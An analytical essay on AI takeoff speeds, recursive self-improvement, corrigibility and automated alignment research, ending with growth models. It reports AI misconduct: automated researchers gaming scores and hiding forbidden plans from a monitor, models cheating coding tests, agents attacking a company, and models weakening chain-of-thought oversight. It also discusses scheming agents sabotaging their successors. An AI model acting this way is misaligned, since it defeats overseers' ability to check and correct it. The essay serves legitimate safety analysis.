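Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most influential recent case for the gradual view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that can do much the same work. The slightly worse AI would already change the world a great deal, so the most extreme changes would come after a period of smaller but obvious ones.

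Christiano made a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins, so the final jump doesn't count toward the slower doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows nearly 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. These rates are extraordinary, and "slow" here means only that people would see the change building up.

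Christiano had an economic reason to expect weaker systems to come first. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum would have bought a system that could merely transform the economy, and its owner would have enjoyed six months of enormous profits. Investors would therefore probably fund the weaker system first. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before an AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it, so research should speed up a little before it speeds up a lot.

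If Christiano is right that improvement will be gradual, people could test systems slightly below human level, and governments would have time to react. But no single actor would control the outcome, because many companies and states would be competing. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky responded to the essay section by section in a September 2021 chat, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). His main objection was that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had built a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have not gone a tenth of the way to the Moon.

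Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release abilities that nothing had developed before. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzees to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but few companies would overlook this for long.

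Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected human ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could build nuclear power stations. So there are designs in which a small change brings many abilities at once, and AI developers might come across one. That seems right, but we can't tell from it whether they will find such a design before they have built several less general systems that are already very useful.

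Yudkowsky also objected to measuring the change by world output, which depends on what machines can do, what people adopt and what regulators allow. A perfect self-driving car adds little to output if governments keep it off the road. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. An AI might also hide its abilities until it no longer had to. Christiano could be right that weaker systems come first and still fail a test based on output if few people get to use them. AI researchers might then have years of warning that never appeared in the economic statistics.

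Yudkowsky again compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, arguing that a mediocre self-improver, just below the threshold, might precede a great one by a month or an hour. Astral Codex Ten questioned this because an AI that merely helps a programmer already contributes to AI self-improvement. In some laboratories, junior staff do much of the work while a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't, so it should be possible for AI to do two-thirds of the research before it can do all of it.

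The evidence from 2026 favours Christiano on this point. AI that does part of the work has arrived before AI that does all of it, as Anthropic's use of Claude illustrates. But world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. The early change is easier to see inside AI companies than in the world economy, roughly as one would expect from Yudkowsky's point about adoption.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed what would happen if investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Christiano expected fewer surprises like AlphaGo in that case, because well-funded rivals would have filled in the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky mildly doubted that the investment would come, but it has. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes trillions of dollars flowing into AI hardware, although El Louadi considers it a bubble. A large, unexpected jump by one company would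 therefore be stronger evidence against Christiano's view now than AlphaGo was.

### Improvement without a self-improver

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI technology can improve recursively without any single system needing to rewrite itself. AI research already consists of many tasks, such as proposing a design, training a model and testing it. As AI improves, it can take over more of these tasks and do them faster. The improved methods then help to automate the remaining tasks.

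Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. A service performs a task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, and developing new services is itself a service. A translation system needs broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but it doesn't need tools for developing AI. A separate development process builds it, tests it and replaces it with a better version. In Drexler's phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". He thinks an agent that keeps transforming itself would be harder to build and would offer customers nothing that these services couldn't.

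Drexler's model allows for fast growth. He calls the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he thinks basic research could run very fast with little human guidance. People would focus on applications, which are outside this fast research loop. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about where the improvement happens and whether it requires a powerful agent with its own goals. If it doesn't, people could get most of the benefits from systems with limited tasks. Drexler doesn't claim that this makes AI safe, because the same systems could help someone build a dangerous agent or carry out an attack.

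Developers have followed part of this plan, as Weco did when it had one agent improve another. But companies haven't separated development from use as cleanly as Drexler recommended. Anthropic sells Claude as a general assistant and also uses it to write its own code, so the system that answers customers' questions can also do an AI developer's work. One general model turned out to be a convenient way to provide both abilities, contrary to Drexler's argument that there is little reason to combine them.

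### The bootstrap fallacy

Doubt that a machine can keep improving itself is older than any of these models. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall examines what some researchers call the bootstrap fallacy, the supposed mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself without limit. Their doubt rests on fifty years of building programs that learned, each of which stopped at a disappointingly low level. EURISKO and its predecessor AM came closest to continued self-improvement before they stalled.

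Hall also gives a theoretical argument for the charge. To learn quickly, a system needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some explanations over others. A stronger bias helps the system learn faster on problems that suit it, but makes the system more likely to get stuck on others. Animals seem to confirm this, since chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build an AI as clever as themselves.

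But Hall rejects the conclusion. Individual scientists get stuck, forget things and die, yet science has no obvious upper limit. Different people bring different biases, and the community eventually finds a bias that suits the problem. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argues, they can build a community of such machines that works as science does. That community could improve itself without a fixed limit. Hall doesn't find this alarming, because a community would take time to assemble and a takeoff would be slower than others had imagined.

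Two of Hall's reasons for calm no longer hold. In 2007 he called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of AI, and he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming is now one of the things AI does best. He also thought it would take a whole supercomputer to approximate one person. If the estimate by Chan and colleagues is roughly right, one company's computers could run millions of artificial researchers, so the company could have the kind of scientific community Hall described almost at once. But millions of copies of one model might share its blind spots, and on Hall's account a scientific community succeeds because its members don't all have the same blind spots.

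El Louadi updated the argument from experience to November 2025, writing that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement and that every experiment had brought modest gains over one or two cycles before levelling off. Weco's seven successive improvements make the claim about one or two cycles out of date, but they don't refute his broader point, because they didn't demonstrate the compounding that Good's fourth premise requires. El Louadi also cites shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, despite rising spending. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, since gains on any test with a maximum score must shrink as models approach it.

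### Harder ideas and the burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. The singularity hypothesis is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they exceed us by several orders of magnitude and control our future. He thinks that a claim this strong is implausible at the outset and needs strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

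Rapid growth often slows down. A 1960 model predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted past growth reasonably well, but birth rates later fell. So people who argue that AI could run away have to show that it is improving quickly now and also explain why that growth would continue through many more doublings.

Thorstad expects self-improvement to slow because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but only through a huge increase in labour and money, because research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, adds his objection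 to Bostrom's model that hardware improved much faster than machine intelligence over fifty years, which suggests that the difficulty of improvement has been rising rather than falling.

The best answer to the fishing argument is that AI could also add researchers as ideas get harder to find. Chips kept improving because research effort grew as fast as the difficulty. Human societies had to find that extra effort elsewhere, but AI that does research could supply it by improving itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* contrasts falling research productivity with Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that growth can still accelerate if returns diminish slowly enough. Thorstad's examples show that ideas get harder to find, but not that the difficulty grows faster than AI could add researchers.

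Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable, but it applies fully only to the strong hypothesis he chose. He points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. Someone could accept that and still worry about safety, because a thousandfold gain in twenty years would leave AI far beyond human ability.

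## The case that safety can be carried forward from one system to the next

Gradual progress would give people time, but that helps only if they can use it to find what is wrong with one system before they build the next. Many alignment researchers think this is possible, and the leading AI companies are counting on it. On this view, people start with a system weak enough to test and correct, and use it to help make its successor safe. Each successor then helps with the next, up to systems far beyond human ability, so people don't have to get safety right in a single attempt.

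Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe this plan clearly in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, though they doubt that it will work as it stands. Agent 0 and human researchers work together on ways to align Agent 1 and estimate how likely it is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, Agent 1 goes to work, and one of its jobs is to help estimate the same risk for Agent 2. No agent has to align or assess a successor much more capable than itself, and people hand over more of the research as the agents improve.

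The plan needs a starting system that accepts correction. If Agent 0 is scheming, it can sabotage the research on Agent 1, which every later system in the chain depends on. Even a system that accepts correction may have a fault that nobody notices, so people and their AI helpers also have to find errors faster than new ones arise. Otherwise the faults will pile up from one generation to the next.

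### Why a correctable system might stay correctable

Paul Christiano made an argument about the first condition in *Corrigibility* (2017). AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, often meaning only that it respects an off switch. Christiano uses the word much more broadly, for an AI that also helps people work out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about what it is doing, leaves them in control of their resources, and makes sure that later AI systems do the same.

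Christiano thinks there is an important exception to Yudkowsky's expectation that a capable AI will protect its goals from change. Suppose an agent chooses what to do by estimating how happy its overseer would be with each possible action. The overseer wants the off button to work, so the agent turns off when someone presses it, without anyone having to balance its incentives. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term goals is much less reliable, since a slight difference between its goals and theirs gives it a reason to resist.

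The first kind of agent doesn't need a full account of human values. It only has to predict that people want to be able to turn it off and don't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky objected that such predictions look easy only to a human. Christiano answered that recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the plan, so an AI clever enough to deceive its overseer can also tell that the overseer would object. That seems right about what the AI can predict, but it leaves open whether training produces an agent that acts on the prediction. An AI can also predict the number of paperclips without wanting any.

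Christiano argues that most agents would want a successor that shares their own preferences, so an agent that has learned a distorted version of what people want would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent would want a successor that shares its *overseer's* preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like its understanding to improve. For example, an AI might wrongly believe that its users care more about short answers than correct ones. If it protected its goals, it would build the same mistake into its successor. If it were corrigible, it would tell the researchers what it was assuming and change the assumption when they objected.

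If this is right, corrigibility reinforces itself. Christiano calls it a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems that start anywhere inside it move towards the same place. He compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. Designers would then have much more room for error than the complexity of human values suggests. A designer who gets only seventeen of twenty parts of a goal right could still succeed if the system helps people find the other three.

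Christiano says that the argument is informal and that the ravine is a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin, so designers have to choose a kind of system in which those changes are unlikely. He also grants that corrigibility learned in training can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that designers can't rely on it to guard against its own failure.

Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. He wouldn't rely on corrigibility unless it were simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the AI thinks, rather than being something it thinks about and might reject. They disagree about how a principle would work in a mind far more capable than ours,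 and tests on today's systems can only partly settle that.

The comparison with a ravine is also incomplete, because a ravine's walls push a walker back wherever they stray, while an overseer corrects only the mistakes they notice. If a system makes a mistake in good faith and the people who check its work like the result, nobody will correct it. Christiano's argument therefore supports the first condition more than the second.

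### Ten known failures and a team of AI researchers

The best evidence that AI can speed up correction comes from an August 2026 experiment, done partly at Anthropic and reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Automated researchers built on Claude tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models of roughly two to seven billion weights. These included deception, where a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, and sycophancy, where it gives up a true answer to agree with the user. They also included obeying instructions hidden in a document and making claims that a source doesn't support.

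For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted its score where the others could build on it. They never saw the test questions, and they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A separate Claude monitor read their code to enforce this.

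The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On each benchmark *b*, it is

closed(*b*) = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is only 0.4, and a benchmark with no improvement at all brings the total to zero. So a method can't score well by fixing one test and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

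On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The team then tested a leading method for each failure further, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But when the researchers optimised against a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise, so the outcome depends on the range of tests that people supply.

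For comparison, the team asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Thirty automated runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

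Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't try their ideas, see the scores and revise them. The automated researchers did this repeatedly, and their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after the check for damage to other abilities. A second attempt might have fixed that. The team concludes only that AI can supply more promising methods than people can. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150.

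Anthropic describes an earlier experiment, in which people could revise their work, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell.

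Another part of the August study comes closer to the agent-by-agent plan. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some alignment training. The score also covers only the ten failures, and it comes from the same kind of audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

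The automated researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in most of them a researcher resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases a researcher tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cases, so the reviewer may share the researchers' blind spots. The team adds that these researchers weren't trying hard to escape detection.

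Chen and colleagues don't claim that the second condition is met in general. When a training run takes half an hour, a researcher can try hundreds of ideas. But some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and each test of a remedy would then take much longer. Alignment could keep improving and still fall behind capability. New kinds of failure are even harder to address, because researchers have no benchmark for a problem until someone finds it.

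### Errors that look like good research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agent-by-agent plan could fail even if every agent is honest, because research can look convincing and pass review but still be wrong. They set aside sabotage, and the case where nobody finds a way to align the next system, since people would know about that failure.

They think this is likely because so much alignment research has no clear test of success. Researchers can check a model's answers to see whether it has become better at maths, but they can't give a powerful AI a real opportunity to do serious harm just to see whether it takes it. They have to measure something safer, such as honesty in an artificial test, and judge how well the result predicts behaviour in real situations. Human judgement about this may be wrong in consistent ways, and an AI trained on human approval will learn to satisfy that judgement.

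The safety assessment has to combine many such results. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that Agent 1 is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. An assessment that wrongly treated the errors as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper's stated uncertainty were correct. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their weights and training.

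Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human feedback removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. It might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI may produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of it may eventually use concepts they can't follow. They note that some errors are already common on hard tasks. Given an impossible coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default.

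The August study is consistent with this. Chen and colleagues cite the paper and say they chose tasks that benchmarks can judge partly because those tasks are safer to automate. The disagreement is about how much of the work benchmarks can judge. The August researchers optimised against tests that people had chosen, and people still had to judge whether those tests measured anything that matters. If AI also chooses the tests, one bad choice will affect all the research that relies on it.

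The usual answer is that science corrects itself. Physicists, for example, abandoned the aether, an invisible medium widely believed to carry light, after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment lacks a safe way to learn from error, because a false conclusion could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. They also say that current systems' misbehaviour is often easy to catch, so their argument is weaker for those systems, as is a similar one from Yudkowsky and Soares.

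The argument also doesn't show that people would do better without AI help, since human research contains undetected errors too and takes longer. Bowkis and colleagues themselves want to make automated research trustworthy. One approach is to split a hard judgement into parts that people can check, for instance by having two AIs debate and a human judge the single point on which they differ. But some parts will still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't cover how to recombine the parts when their errors are related. Another approach is to train an AI on tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally well on those they can't, but people would then need a way to find out whether it has.

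### The last piece of alignment work

Conitzer's simpler objection, published in November 2026, is that fully automated alignment research is a contradiction in terms. If people hand all of it to an AI, making that AI is itself alignment work, and the last they will do. From then on, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or not, and nobody outside it will correct it. He doubts people can do this last piece well when they don't yet have a clear idea of what could go wrong. Leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw them.

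Conitzer allows one possible exception. If the AI could simulate human beings perfectly, it could go on consulting them after real people had left the process. But nobody can do this, and an imperfect simulation would rely on the AI's own learned model of people, which is one of the things the designers had to get right from the start.

This brings back the reliance on a single attempt that the agent-by-agent plan was supposed to avoid. People may get many attempts with weaker systems, but at some point they hand over control, and that handover has to succeed. Christiano's argument would make it easier, since the system would only have to start inside the basin, but people still wouldn't get a second chance if they had misjudged where the basin ends.

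The objection applies only if people leave the process completely. Conitzer thinks it is sensible to use capable AI to help with alignment, and that if a runaway is going to start anyway, an automated alignment process is better than nothing. But the work may go too fast for people to follow, and even if they have to approve each step, they may defer to the AI. He compares them to judges in bail hearings, who may be reluctant to overrule even a fairly simple program that labels a person high-risk. It would be much harder to overrule a superhuman AI about the safety of an even more capable one.

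### What the companies say they need before going on

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, partly because it could also do alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that whether and how to proceed must depend on the company's ability to preserve human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". The company admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that safety may not keep pace with capability. It promises to slow or stop work on any system it can't sufficiently safeguard, but OpenAI itself would decide when to do so.

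OpenAI says it recently acted on this promise. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It placed further restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August, and the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by another 59% in the following week. But its researchers gave other models more computing power, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow the research as a whole.

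Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, defends OpenAI's decision to keep developing AI by arguing that alignment research and general progress have usually advanced together. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only when models began to work through problems in writing that people or other AIs could read. OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of this text, so that they have no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki wants increasingly automated research to produce more such tools and to build up the evidence that each more capable system is safe.

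He also reports that this tool is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. This is a bad sign for the agent-by-agent plan, because one of the main ways to find errors is becoming less useful as the systems improve. Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they go further, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until those standards exist.

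Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It argues that a company pausing alone would mostly change who is in the lead. But the means of verification don't exist yet, and training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, so for now the company is committed to helping build those means but not to limiting its own research.

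Anthropic says it is unsure what would happen to alignment if AI built its own successors. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they found none. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might grow more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. Anthropic adds that people may never be able to build the tools they would need to determine which of these was happening.

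## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

The dispute over a runaway turns on two effects that work against each other. As AI gets better it can do more research, but the improvements that remain take more research to find. Bostrom compared the two with a fraction. To work out how capability would grow over time, one needs an equation, and the usual one is

*dA/dt = kA^r*

Here *A* is the AI's capability and *dA/dt* is the amount it gains per month. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The growth exponent *r* sets how much a rise in capability speeds up the next rise. When *A* doubles, the monthly gain becomes 2^*r* times as large.

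A system that is twice as capable has to gain twice as much each month to keep growing at the same percentage rate. At *r* = 1 it does, and growth is exponential, like compound interest. At *r* = 0 the gain is the same every month, so capability follows a straight line. At *r* = ½ capability rises roughly with the square of the time elapsed, which is faster than a straight line, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and capability grows without limit as it approaches a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

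The difference is easiest to see in doublings. Going from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of going from 1 to 2, at 2^*r* times the speed, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months:

| Growth exponent *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 96 months | 30 years |
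| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 1.5 months | 56 months |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. With *r* = 1.3, the first ten take about 56 months, and all the later doublings, infinitely many of them, fit into the next eight. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. Growth fades but capability never stops rising, and after thirty years it has increased a thousandfold.

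The date of the singularity depends heavily on how far the exponent is above 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec set *k* and the starting capability to 1 and wrote the exponent as (*n* + 1)/*n*. The curve then becomes vertical at time *n*, so an exponent of 2 gives a singularity after one unit of time, 1.1 after ten, and 1.01 after a hundred.

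Uncertainty about the exponent makes average dates for a singularity almost meaningless. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. The threshold exponent is still 1. But if someone knows that the exponent is above 1 and can't rule out values arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to come in the model.

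### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent is only a number until something ties it to research. Most authors start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress:

*dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)*

*L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers doing the same work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.8, progress becomes only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

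With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Technology has still kept growing exponentially, and Jones's explanation is that it allowed the population to grow exponentially too, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, *C*, and let *A* measure how efficiently it uses that power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

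*r* = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, a doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.74 through the larger workforce and by 0.71 through the greater difficulty of new ideas. The growth rate becomes 1.23 times as high, and *r* is 1.3, as in the bottom row of the table. If β is 1.1 instead, the difficulty factor is 0.47, the growth rate falls to 81% of its earlier level, and *r* is 0.7.

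Below, *r* always means the growth exponent, but Chan and colleagues and Li and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort. The ratio passes 1 at the same point as the growth exponent, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but they can differ a good deal on how fast. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.6, and using it as the growth exponent would put the singularity at 35 months instead of 64. The two are equal when β is 1, which is very near the average value that Chan and colleagues use, so confusing them makes little difference in their example.

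Some changes that look important affect only *k* and leave the exponent unchanged. If a company doubled its computing power once, the series in the example would end after about 37 months rather than 64. If it permanently moved half of its AI researchers to safety work, the series would end after about 111 months. Li and colleagues show that diverting effort stops the acceleration only if the diverted share keeps rising with capability. In this example, the company would have to divert 58% of its AI researchers by the time capability had grown tenfold, and over 92% by the time it had grown a thousandfold. Growth would then be exponential. Whether the safety work succeeded would be a separate question, because safety research has its own λ and β.

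### More researchers or better ones

In this derivation, AI only becomes more efficient to run. Ord points out that it describes an efficiency explosion, or labour explosion, in which the number of copies of a researcher keeps growing but the researcher never becomes more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Chan and colleagues consider the case where better methods produce more capable systems rather than more copies. They get the same equation if they assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

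This assumption can determine whether the loop speeds up or fades. If a 1% improvement in *A* adds only half a percent to the effective research workforce, then with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the workforce contributes 0.4 to the exponent instead of 0.8, and *r* drops from 1.3 to 0.9. The loop then fades, even though duplication and the difficulty of ideas are unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues make the general point that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop.

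In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to measuring ability by headcount at all, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He divides AI research into many necessary tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Efficiency increases the amount of work AI does on the tasks it can perform, while capability increases the share of tasks it can perform.

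In the long run, neither automating more tasks nor making AI more efficient can make up for a lack of the other. If people must still do a tenth of the tasks and nothing can stand in for their work, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone, however many copies of the AI are running. If AI can do every task but becomes no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each. In Tadepalli's model, the growth exponent eventually becomes 1 + λ*m* − β, where *m* is the smaller of two responses to better technology: how fast AI labour expands, and how fast the limit set by human-only tasks rises. The loop can speed up without ever reaching full automation, but the human share of tasks must shrink quickly enough.

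He leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be a harder limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where extra researchers can't easily make up for a lack of experiments. In that case, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then accelerate without end only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But if β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. So if researchers are such a poor substitute for computing power, an explosion driven by software alone looks very unlikely.

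### How long one trip round the loop takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next. In a real loop, each trip around takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. It varies with the kind of improvement. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades.

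If every trip around the loop takes the same time and adds the square of the current capability, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth trip, 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same rule, *dA/dt* = *A*², reaches infinity after one unit of time. The step-by-step version grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, because it makes a finite number of trips in any finite time and each trip adds a finite amount.

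To reach infinity by some date, the loop must go round infinitely often before that date, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's puzzles about infinitely many steps. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* of a year, the first million trips take about 14 years, the first trillion about 28, and the total increases without limit. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*² of a year, all the trips together take less than 20 months. Ord proves that growth has a singularity if and only if it meets the Zeno condition and capability eventually passes every finite level.

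The second requirement is surprisingly weak. Capability can rise by less and less on each trip, as long as the total gain eventually exceeds any limit. But no gain, however large, can make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly. In Ord's comparison, a system that multiplies its capability by 2^*A* on every trip has no singularity if its generation time shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the trip. A system that adds only 1/*n* to its capability on each trip does have one if its generation time shrinks as 1/*n*^1.01.

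A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to make capability infinite at a finite date. If each trip around the loop takes three months and multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that only outruns every exponential.

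Continuous equations can also produce the second kind, fast growth without a singularity, but only in a narrow range of cases. One example is *dA/dt* = *A* log(*A*), where the growth rate rises slightly faster than capability. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes a little more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. Ord concludes that fast growth without a singularity becomes the normal case when improvement comes in separate trips around the loop and the generation time can't shrink to zero.

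### Solomonoff's four years, with and without a floor

The clearest example of a shrinking generation time is the one given earlier, in which the speed of research machines goes to infinity within four years because each doubling takes half as long as the last. It comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who expected self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. In Ord's retelling, the machines have taken over the work behind Moore's law, the doubling of computer speeds about every two years.

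Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used a similar switch from human to machine labour. In his model, steady human effort produces ordinary Moore's law, and the singularity appears once computers do the research at a rate proportional to their own speed. He also found that speeds don't have to double with each generation. A singularity still occurs if the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast. These two cases correspond to the two series of trips described above.

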